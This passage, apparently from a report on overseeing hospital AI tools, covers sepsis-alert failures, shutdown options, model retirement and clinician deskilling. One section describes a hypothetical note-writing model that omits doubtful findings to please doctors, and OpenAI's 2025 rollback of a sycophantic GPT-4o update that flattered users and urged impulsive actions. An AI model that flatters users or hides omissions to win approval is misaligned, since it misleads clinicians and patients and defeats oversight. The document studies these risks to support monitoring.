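Finlayson and colleagues treat the episode as dataset shift. They argue that COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so a model that had learned to link the two began to raise false alarms. Wong and colleagues are more cautious, because they did not test accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients, who set off more alerts even when the model is as accurate as before.

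A rough calculation from the published counts shows that cancelled operations alone can't account for the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%, not 21%. The patients who came in must therefore have differed from those the hospitals had before, though they may not have had more sepsis. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well, despite a large difference in alerts. This could happen if the virus raised everyone's score together, which would keep the patients in the same order but push far more of them past the fixed threshold of 6. If so, Michigan might have solved much of the problem with a higher threshold, though it could hardly have known this in April 2020.

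A hospital can detect a sudden shift of this kind with a simple chart. Take an invented hospital with 400 inpatients, of whom 9% normally have an alert on a given day, or 36 patients. Chance alone would rarely move that figure above 53. If the hospital had followed the average of the 24, then in the week that began 14 days after its first case it would have had about 270 inpatients and 41 alerts a day. The count alone looks unremarkable. As a share of patients, though, 41 out of 270 is 15%, and chance would rarely take the figure above 38. The chart would have given a warning perhaps a week before Michigan's pause, provided that somebody was plotting the share and not the count. (A real chart would need somewhat wider limits, because a patient who has an alert today is likely to have another tomorrow.)

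Slow shifts are much harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on the earlier patients. No nurse would notice one extra missed case in 100, spread over several weeks and shifts. QRISK2, a heart-risk calculator used by British family doctors, gave some patients wrong scores for about seven years before anyone noticed.

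Finlayson and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to watch for the causes of a shift as well as its effects. They group the causes into changes in technology, in patients and setting, and in behaviour. A new laboratory test can alter what a result means. A routine update of the record system can redefine one of the model's inputs, and a merger can bring in patients unlike those the model was built on. Changes in how hospitals get paid for sepsis can affect how often doctors record it. The IT department or the finance office will know about most of these changes before the model's output shifts, but neither has much reason to tell the people who oversee the AI unless a procedure requires it.

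To find missed cases, a hospital has to identify its sepsis patients without using the model and then look up the scores the model gave them. The original Michigan study is an example of this process, called local validation. It requires analysts and data from a few thousand hospital stays, and somebody has to repeat it when practice changes.

### What Epic managed to correct

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan validation came out, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Version 2 uses a different kind of model, which combines many small decision trees, and a current international definition of sepsis. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data before using it, which STAT's *Epic overhauls sepsis model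 amid scrutiny* (2022) called a major policy shift.

The first large outside test came three and a half years after the release. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned version 2 on its own records. The AUC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth. Version 1, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 was better at every site and every threshold. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis (AUC 0.80 to 0.90), so Epic seems to have largely removed the model's reliance on clinicians' own suspicions.

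The sites differed a great deal in other ways. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. A hospital that simply copied another's setting could miss many cases or drown in alerts. Applied to the same 1,000 admissions as before, the results look like this:

| Of 1,000 admissions, 70 with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
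| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 23 | about 160 | 47 |
| Version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | 42 | about 160 | 28 |
| Version 2, MetroHealth, 2023–24 | 42 | about 40 | 28 |

The two Michigan rows are not strictly comparable, because the studies defined sepsis differently. The second row also overstates the share of sepsis cases that version 2 finds. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is back, and the researchers excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the criteria before then. With those patients counted, version 2 finds about 29 of the 70 and misses 41, although staff had probably recognized many of the early cases on arrival. The alert burden also remains heavy, since staff would have to look into 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours.

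*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a sepsis model on 31,951 stays at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. The usual method uses only the highest score from each stay, and it gave an AUC of 0.86. But nurses respond to alerts as they come, without knowing which score will be the highest. When the researchers judged the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

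They then modelled muting the alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to make them bearable, and the AUC fell to 0.53. A patient who is going to develop sepsis often sets off a false alarm early on, and the muting then silences the alert when it matters. This weakens the case for muting, which Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the burden of alerts. However, Tufts tested the general version of the model, without local tuning. The tuned versions at the other four systems scored 0.75 to 0.85 when Wong and colleagues judged each score over a 12-hour window, so tuning may explain much of the gap. Nobody has published hour-by-hour results for a tuned model with muting.

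Epic evidently could correct its model substantially, but the correction was slow to reach patients. The four systems in the 2026 study, which all had their own researchers, adopted version 2 between one year and a little over two years after its release. In August 2025, three years after the release, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations were still on version 1. Epic recently told Vaidya that a critical meta-analysis of its models had drawn mostly on first-generation versions. That is a fair reply about its current product, but it offers less reassurance to patients in hospitals that still run the old one.

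This limits the case for integration, because a correction that needs training on each hospital's records can't take effect at a hospital until that training is done there. Dependence on the tool also hinders testing. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently side by side before choosing one, but the hospitals relied too heavily on the alerts to switch them off.

### Comparing the harms

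A hospital that suspects a fault can keep the tool running, suspend it, or replace it with another. The sensible choice is the one with the least expected harm between now and the vendor's fix. For each choice that harm is roughly

*H* = *A* × (*m* + *c* × *f*) + *S*

where *A* is the number of patients admitted before the fix arrives, *m* is the share of them whom staff treat too late, *f* is the number of false alarms per patient, *c* is the harm one false alarm does by taking staff away from somebody else, and *S* is the one-off harm of changing systems.

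The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital admits 50 patients a day, and its EHR vendor promises to repair the sepsis alert in 100 days, so *A* is 5,000. Harm is measured in sepsis patients treated late, and 100 false alarms do as much harm as one late treatment. A rival tool would take 60 days to install, and mistakes during the switch would do as much harm as 10 late treatments.

| Choice | Late treatments per 1,000 admissions | False alarms per 1,000 admissions | Total harm over 100 days |
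|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the faulty tool | 15 | 400 | 95 |
| Suspend; nurses reliably score vital signs by hand | 14 | 100 | 75 |
| Suspend; nobody has time to score by hand | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Replace; hand scoring for the first 60 days | 10 once installed | 50 once installed | 76 |
| Replace; faulty tool stays on for the first 60 days | 10 once installed | 50 once installed | 88 |

The hospital should suspend the tool if it has a good fallback. If nobody has time for the hand scoring, the hospital would be right to leave the faulty alert on, because suspending it does more harm than keeping it (100 against 95). The alert still catches a few patients staff would otherwise miss. The fallback can also get worse the longer staff rely on the alert, if they lose some of their skill at hand scoring.

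The length of the wait for a repair doesn't affect the choice between keeping and suspending the tool, because both harms grow at a steady rate, but it matters a great deal for replacement. If the repair took a year instead of 100 days, the harm would be about 274 under suspension with good hand scoring and about 215 under replacement. But 60 days is an optimistic estimate for choosing, connecting and testing a new tool. If installation takes a year and the repair takes 100 days, replacement does nothing for the patients at risk before the repair arrives.

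False alarms do more harm when staff are busier. If a pandemic stretches the nurses so far that 50 false alarms, rather than 100, delay one other patient, the faulty tool delays 23 patients per 1,000 admissions, while switching it off with no fallback delays 20. Michigan may well have been in this position in April 2020. In calmer times, the case for suspending version 1 was less clear than its AUC suggests. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* reports Epic's finding that the model identified about 10% more septic patients than the older SIRS rules, a checklist based on signs such as temperature and heart rate. That is the vendor's own figure, but the comparison is relevant because many hospitals would have gone back to SIRS.

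The example has so far assumed that the hospital is certain of the fault, but at the start it rarely is. Suppose that keeping the tool causes a harm of 19 per 1,000 admissions if it is faulty, but only 10 if it is working and the patients really are sicker. If *p* is the probability of a fault, the expected harm of keeping the tool is 10 + 9*p*. Good hand scoring causes a harm of 15, so the hospital should suspend the tool once it puts the probability of a fault above about 56%. The poor fallback causes a harm of 20, so switching to it would be worse than keeping the tool even if the fault were certain. Preparing a good fallback in advance therefore lets a hospital suspend the tool before it is certain of the fault. Without one, it may have to keep using the tool even after the vendor has admitted the fault.

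### Why a misaligned language model would be harder to notice

The flood of alerts at Michigan was very easy to notice. The alerts interrupted people and could be counted, and patients' later diagnoses showed which ones had been wrong. Faults are much harder to notice in a language model that drafts notes or gives advice, particularly if it typically errs by leaving something out.

Recent evaluations suggest that omissions are the larger problem. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025) reported rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions, after clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real requests for specialist advice and found that harmful omissions made up about 77% of the errors. Newer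 models may make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Neither group was looking for misalignment, but their methods show how much work it takes to find an omission, because an expert has to know what should have been there.

Misalignment would probably also be patchy. Suppose a model omits twice as much as usual, but only in one kind of visit that makes up 5% of the total. The overall omission rate would rise from 3.45% to 3.62%, a difference that would look like chance in a general audit. The hospital would check enough notes from those visits only if it already suspected a problem there. A single bad note would barely raise its suspicion of misalignment, and would not bring it close to the 56% in the example above.

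The echo in the sepsis model is a useful precedent, though it came from a design choice rather than misalignment. From the day Epic released it, version 1 favoured patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. More than five years passed before anyone published a measurement of this, even though the researchers had a formula that administrators could read, a single score to test and a time stamp on every order. In 2021 an editorial published with the first Michigan study warned that more complex tools "may present insurmountable barriers to local external validation", and a general-purpose language model is far more complex than any model the editorial examined. For an AI note-writer, the closest equivalent to the time stamps is the recording of the visit. A hospital that keeps a sample of recordings, and has clinicians list the important findings before they see the draft, can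 at least measure what the drafts leave out.

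## Switching a tool off at the hospital, the vendor or the model provider

A hospital that has decided to suspend a tool has to find out where to switch it off. The control may be in the hospital's own record system, on the vendor's servers, or in the service through which a company such as OpenAI sells access to its model. Some hospitals also run a copy of a model on their own machines.

### Four places to stop a tool

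The speeds below are rough and assume that somebody with the authority has already decided to act.

| Switch | Who can act | Likely speed | Who loses the tool | What may break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting in the record system | The hospital's analysts | Minutes | One hospital or health system | Lists and rules that read the tool's output |
| Vendor's servers | The tool's vendor | Minutes to hours | Every customer, or those the vendor picks | The same functions everywhere, even where the tool was working well |
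| Model provider's service | The provider, sometimes on a government's order | Hours to a day | Users of every product built on the model | Tools whose users didn't know they depended on the model |
| Copy on the hospital's machines | The hospital | Minutes | One hospital, while copies elsewhere keep running | Whatever the hospital has built on its copy |

The setting in the record system is the easiest switch to use, and it affects nobody else. An analyst can hide an alert and leave the score running in the background, as Michigan apparently did with its sepsis model. But the setting doesn't control anything that bypasses the record, such as messages to staff phones. The review *High Time for Pathology AI* advises departments to decide in advance what level of error should trigger a suspension. It also recommends a rollback plan for every update and, where a change warrants it, a new test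 before anybody switches the tool back on.

A vendor can stop its tool for all customers at once, as the supplier of a British record system did when it remotely disabled the QRISK2 heart-risk calculator. This suits a coding error but can do harm when the fault is dataset shift. Suppose a sepsis alert runs in 200 hospitals of equal size and has gone wrong in 20 of them. The earlier example put the harm per 1,000 admissions at 19 with a faulty alert, 10 with a working one and 15 with good hand scoring. For every 1,000 admissions at each hospital:

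| Who switches off | Total harm across 200 hospitals |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,180 |
| The 20 affected hospitals | 2,100 |
| All 200 | 3,000 |

Switching the tool off everywhere is the worst choice here, and is better than doing nothing only if more than about 56% of the hospitals have the fault. The vendor would do better to warn all 200 hospitals and help each one check its own results.

Switching a model off at the provider affects the most people, and the provider may have to do it for reasons unrelated to health care. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, because the government feared that attackers could get round the models' safeguards. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company suspended both models for everyone (Fortune,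 2026). The Associated Press reported in Newsday that Fable 5 became widely available again at the end of the month, while the other model returned only for selected organisations. Anthropic had released the models days before the ban, so few clinical tools can have depended on them. If the order had covered a model that a note-writing tool had used for a year, hospitals could have stopped getting draft notes that day, unless the vendor had a second model ready.

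### Claude's removal from US health agencies

Three months earlier, US health agencies had to give up Claude at short notice because of a contract dispute, not a safety fault. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with six months to phase them out. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reports that the government's purchasing agency ended its government-wide deal with Anthropic the same day. The deal had let each agency use Claude for $1 a year.

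The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, had taken up the offer. It did not use the six months. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* reports that an AI official there warned staff on the Friday that the department would soon disable Claude. On Monday, March 2, HHS told employees that they could no longer log in "as of today" and should move their work to another approved tool. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* adds that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available. The reported uses were office work, such as writing, coding and reviewing studies, not bedside care.

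HHS cut off access before looking into the consequences. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes a second email from that Monday, which called the shutdown temporary and told the technology chiefs of HHS's divisions to start planning in case they had to remove Claude from other systems too. For the time being, they were to focus on "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives" and make no changes. An office can tolerate this order of events because someone who loses a chatbot for a week mostly works more slowly. A hospital would need to find dependencies, such as the bed waiting list, before switching a tool off.

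A fast shutdown can destroy work even in an office. Raw Story, retelling an article in The Hill, reports that HHS employees lost chats, coding projects and other work with only hours' notice and no time to save anything. It attributes the shutdown to Anthropic, but HHS said in emails in March that it had disabled access itself, so the story may be about a separate shutdown. Either way, the lesson for a hospital is to export its prompts, templates and logs before switching a tool off, if patients can safely wait that long.

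The transition was less abrupt in Elsa, the FDA's internal AI platform, which already gave staff access to several models, including Gemini, through one screen. An FDA employee told NOTUS that Claude was still available in Elsa just after HHS had closed its own access. A banner on an internal website announced that Gemini would become the main model and encouraged staff to start trying it. At the end of May, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reported that the FDA had completed the move.

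The same employee expected the change to "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". Reviewers had spent a year learning to write prompts for Claude, and the employee thought nothing could replace it for serious scientific work. This is one anonymous person's forecast, made before the move. Elsa was only nine months old at the time, so the 18 months must include work from before its launch. Some of the reviewers' skill probably carried over to Gemini, though nobody seems to have measured how much. The complaint is still believable, because people learn where a particular model tends to go wrong, and that knowledge is of little use with another one.

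Switching models partway through a piece of work can also make the results inconsistent. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) warns that if the FDA reviewed a company's application partly with Claude and partly with Gemini, the file could contain conflicting analyses. In a hospital, the chart of a patient who stayed through a change of model would contain notes drafted by both. If one model tended to leave out medication changes and the other doubtful findings, a doctor reading the whole chart would have to watch for both kinds of omission. Labelling each note with the model that drafted it would help.

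Elsa's model will be harder to replace next time. In May 2026 the FDA released version 4.0 of Elsa and merged more than 40 data sources and systems into a platform that it has begun to connect to Elsa. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's AI chief, said in the FDA's announcement that staff used to bring data to Elsa, but "now, Elsa sits on top of our data". Staff can also build their own agents and workflows in Elsa. Changing the model itself might again take little time, but the FDA would have to retest all of these.

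### Why the Pentagon took longer

Federal agencies that already had a second model found the ban fairly easy to follow. FedScoop reports that about 100 engineers at the Treasury moved to other coding tools without trouble. The State Department had built its internal chatbot on several models and could drop Claude. Claude was the only model listed for two NASA chatbots, one running and one planned, and it was not clear that either had an alternative.

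The Pentagon had the hardest job. It had to remove each connection to Claude separately and put the replacement through security reviews, which took longer than changing the model itself. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on the military's classified networks, as saying "it's simple to swap out the models". Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Kahn also worried that in the first weeks with a new model, people would still be checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the replacement made different ones. The heaviest users would be the most exposed because they had built the most around Claude. In a hospital, these might well be the doctors whom colleagues ask for help with the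 note-writer.

In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in military operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The six months ran out at the end of August. Vincent reported on September 11 that officials expected to finish the classified work by October (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In a Korean account of the BBC's reporting, 정 wrote that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by about October 5, and attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained it (*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026). The whole removal took a little over seven months, even with the backing of the president and the defence secretary, a level of authority that few hospital projects have.

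The civilian ban lasted only a few weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that federal judge Rita Lin blocked it on March 26 but gave the government seven days to appeal. By April 6 federal workers were hearing that they could log back in to Claude, according to Swift's *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (2026). It is unclear whether HHS restored its staff's access, and in late May Elsa was running on Gemini despite the ruling. In August, Lin ruled that most of the government's measures were unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own blacklisting of the company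 on September 25. By late 2026 the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, but the general ban on civilian use was no longer in force.

These cases apply only partly to hospitals. None of the agencies had to show that the replacement was safe for patients, which would have required local validation, but most hospital tools are also much smaller than the Pentagon's. The agencies' experience still suggests that leaving a model is much easier when staff already have access to a second one, and that the time needed depends more on the model's connections to other systems and on staff habits than on the model itself.

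The agencies also had trouble telling where they were using Claude. FedScoop reviewed the AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it called almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, listed a cybersecurity product from Andesite AI that used Claude through Amazon's cloud. Two companies, Andesite and Amazon, therefore stood between the department and Anthropic.

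### OpenAI's rollback of an over-agreeable model

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

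This was misalignment in the plain sense, because OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it had "trained and deployed a model that so clearly has different goals" from those it wanted. Training seems to have caused the problem. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The hypothetical note-writer that learned to please doctors by leaving out doubtful findings would have gone wrong in much the same way.

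OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the faulty update was in use for about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

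No hospital and few vendors could have corrected a model that fast. After three years, many hospitals still did not have Epic's corrected sepsis model. OpenAI could act without its users because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version. A hospital that wants the same protection needs to know whether its vendor keeps the previous version ready to run.

Central control also spread the fault quickly. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes lacked detail. Its evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Microsoft's A/B tests of new models for Dragon Copilot can catch a model that doctors dislike, but are much less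 likely to catch one they like for the wrong reasons.

The fault probably never reached medical products built on GPT-4o. These products use OpenAI's models through a separate connection called an API, and *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, which tests language models on Swedish medicine, reports that the sycophantic version was never available through the API. But a doctor who asked ChatGPT about a diagnosis that week could have encountered it, and might have received agreement when a warning was needed. ChatGPT's users could also see the flattery, whereas omissions in draft notes might bring no complaints to prompt a rollback.

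### When the provider changes or retires a model

A provider can also take away a model that a hospital wants to keep. Suppose a hospital has tested a note-writing tool on its own patients and found it safe. If the provider then replaces the underlying model, the hospital's test results are for a model no longer in use. If the provider retires the model, the vendor has to switch to another by the provider's deadline, even if nobody has finished testing the replacement.

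A model's name may not reveal such changes. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) criticises a review of language models in mental health care for treating GPT-4 as a single model, although OpenAI released several dated versions that behaved differently. Between the March and June 2023 versions, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its answers to questions from the US medical licensing exam also changed. Although the prime-number task is not clinical, the drop shows how much a model can change under the same name within three months. The Swedish benchmark also found different results for two versions of Claude 3.5 released a few months apart.

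A vendor can usually reduce the surprise by requesting a specific dated version of the model from the provider instead of the current one. This keeps the model stable for now, but the provider can still retire that version later. A hospital that wants to choose when its model changes may also wait longer for corrections, because a fix in the current version doesn't reach the hospital until the vendor switches to that version.

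*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, advises laboratories to record the exact model and version they have validated, and to reassess performance after any substantive update. This is sensible advice, but following it can take a lot of clinician time. In the earlier example, distinguishing a 2% omission rate from a 4% one took about 1,100 notes from each group. If a clinician needs ten minutes to check a note against the recording of the visit, checking 1,100 notes from the new version takes about 183 hours, or between four and five working weeks. If the provider changed its model four times a year, the checks would occupy one clinician for over four months of the year. Most hospitals would presumably check fewer notes and accept that they might miss a real change.

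Retiring a model also destroys evidence, because nobody outside the provider can then repeat an input to check whether the model misled doctors and would do so again. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, which proposes standards for clinical research on these models, suggests that researchers keep transcripts or a fixed sample of outputs so that their findings still make sense once the original model is unavailable. Hospitals would be wise to do the same. Published cases of a hospital losing a validated tool because a provider retired its model are hard to find, perhaps because this seldom happens or because hospitals rarely learn which model they had.

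### Models that the maker cannot recall

A hospital can avoid forced changes by running a model itself. Companies that make open-weight models publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. Companies are still releasing open-weight models for clinical use. On December 3, 2026, *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) reported the launch of MedGemma 2, which Google has trained to handle health records and medical literature. A hospital could build a tool on such a model and keep the same version for years. It could also rerun old cases on that version during an investigation, which it can't do with a hosted model that the provider has retired.

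The drawback is that only the hospital can stop or repair its copy. When OpenAI found its model too agreeable, it replaced the model for everyone within about a day. If Google found a dangerous fault in an open model, it could publish a warning and a better version, but it could not replace the copy in a hospital's data centre, and it might not know which hospitals had downloaded the model. A frozen model also remains exposed to dataset shift. The hospital therefore has to watch for news of faults, test new versions and install them itself.

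Even a hospital that can do this work should not assume that a newer model is better. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, a study across several hospitals, found that later models scored higher on average, but that scores varied widely among models released in the same period. It advises hospitals to freeze the version they use and evaluate again before upgrading.

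Vendors also build on downloadable models, so a hospital may have a copy without knowing it. Two US House committees investigated a similar problem with Chinese open-weight models in American companies. They reported that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products that do not disclose its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The coding company Anysphere did roughly this when it built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of it only after an independent developer identified the original, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

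The committees write in their foreword that replacing AI models and the products derived from them can take months. The food delivery company DoorDash told the investigators that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. News coverage has made removal sound slower than this evidence suggests. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports a warning that once Chinese models have taken root, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The committees do mention years and billions in the foreword, but they are describing foreign technology that has become embedded, with Huawei's network equipment as their main example.

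DoorDash's figures fit what happened at the Pentagon and the Treasury, where the time taken also depended on how many other systems relied on the model. The committees were mainly concerned with Chinese influence, not patient safety, and none of the three companies in the investigation is a hospital. But the committees also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product and where they came from. This would help a hospital with any faulty model, because without such a list, a warning from the model's maker reaches only the people who already know they are using it.

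### Permanent withdrawal in the NHS

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has a written procedure for permanently taking a digital tool out of use. The UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) outlines it in *Planning for managing legacy systems and decommissioning digital healthcare technologies*, guidance last reviewed in January 2023. The guidance calls this planning essential, although the law does not require it, and advises hospitals to start before they buy. During procurement, the hospital and the developer should agree how decommissioning will work and record the product's end date if they know it.

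In England and Wales, the hospital then works through section 7.4 of a clinical safety standard called DCB0160. The section has four parts. Here is how they might apply to the invented hospital's sepsis alert:

| What the standard covers | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Whether the removal needs its own clinical risk management process | Decide that it does, because the waiting list for intensive-care beds ranks patients by the alert's score |
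| The technology that comes next | Test the new tool, or train nurses in hand scoring, before the old alert stops |
| Migration of data | Copy the raw scores, alerts and version dates to a secure store before the vendor deletes them |
| A clinical safety case report | Set out each hazard, what the hospital has done about it and the evidence that this works |

A clinical safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Hospitals more often write one before switching a system on. Requiring one before a removal is useful because switching a system off can also hurt patients. For the sepsis alert, the evidence might be a test showing that the waiting list still ranks the sickest patients first without the score.

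The procedure takes time, so it suits a planned exit better than an emergency. A hospital that finds a dangerous fault should suspend the tool first, then write the safety case before making the removal permanent. Under the guidance, hospitals must also weigh the danger of keeping an old system against the danger of removing it.

That comparison changes when a developer stops supporting its product. The developer no longer monitors safety or fixes bugs. Nobody adjusts the tool when the patient population changes, which is a particular concern for software that relies on data, according to the guidance. If no developer remains, the hospital may take on the liability for using the tool. A hospital that uses an open-weight model and never updates it puts itself in a similar position by choice.

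Under the guidance, the developer should provide the information a hospital needs for its plan. This is reasonable for a company that owns its whole product, but a vendor that rents the model behind its note-writing tool may not know the end date either, because the model provider sets it.

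## Treating patients while the tool is off

When the sepsis alert is off, staff still have to find the patients with sepsis. A fallback requires another way to get the information the tool supplied, people who can act without the tool, and time for the extra work. In the invented hospital, nurses need a score they can calculate from vital signs. They also need to know which scores mean they should call a doctor, and to have a few spare minutes for each patient.

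Each of these declines while the tool works well. Paper forms and backup screens go out of date because nobody uses them. Experienced nurses leave, and the new ones have never scored a patient by hand. Managers see that nurses have spare time and give each of them more patients. None of this harms anyone until somebody switches the tool off, so a hospital can lose its fallback over several years without knowing.

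### Detection without AI in four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

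Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The clinics were in a trial that switched the AI on or off automatically by date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction, when the doctors were getting used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

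The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterward. The margin of error for this 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In the same three months as the 22.4% figure, the rate with AI was 25.3%. A clinic that compared only its days with and without AI would have concluded that the tool was helping. It would have needed the pre-AI rate to see that its doctors might have got worse.

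*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the earlier and later patients differed, nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, the study included only 19 doctors, and two secondary measures did not fall significantly. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered detection, and the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest.

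The change in caseload is harder to dismiss. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the patients who had been waiting longest were also the least ill, the doctors may have had less to find. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the suspension as a possible confounder.

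The objection about secondary measures is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, by about the same proportion as the detection rate did, although chance could explain the drop. Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall, so the doctors may have missed mostly smaller growths. But advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a large drop.

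The drop was also uneven. The five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4% and accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. Clinics that started with the highest rates fell furthest, as would be expected if they had just had an unusually good three months. The researchers told The Hospitalist that a fall in several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". They may be right, and the study gives hospitals a reason to test a fallback, but it is a less reliable guide to how much skill they will lose.

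### Later studies of skill after AI

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

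| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

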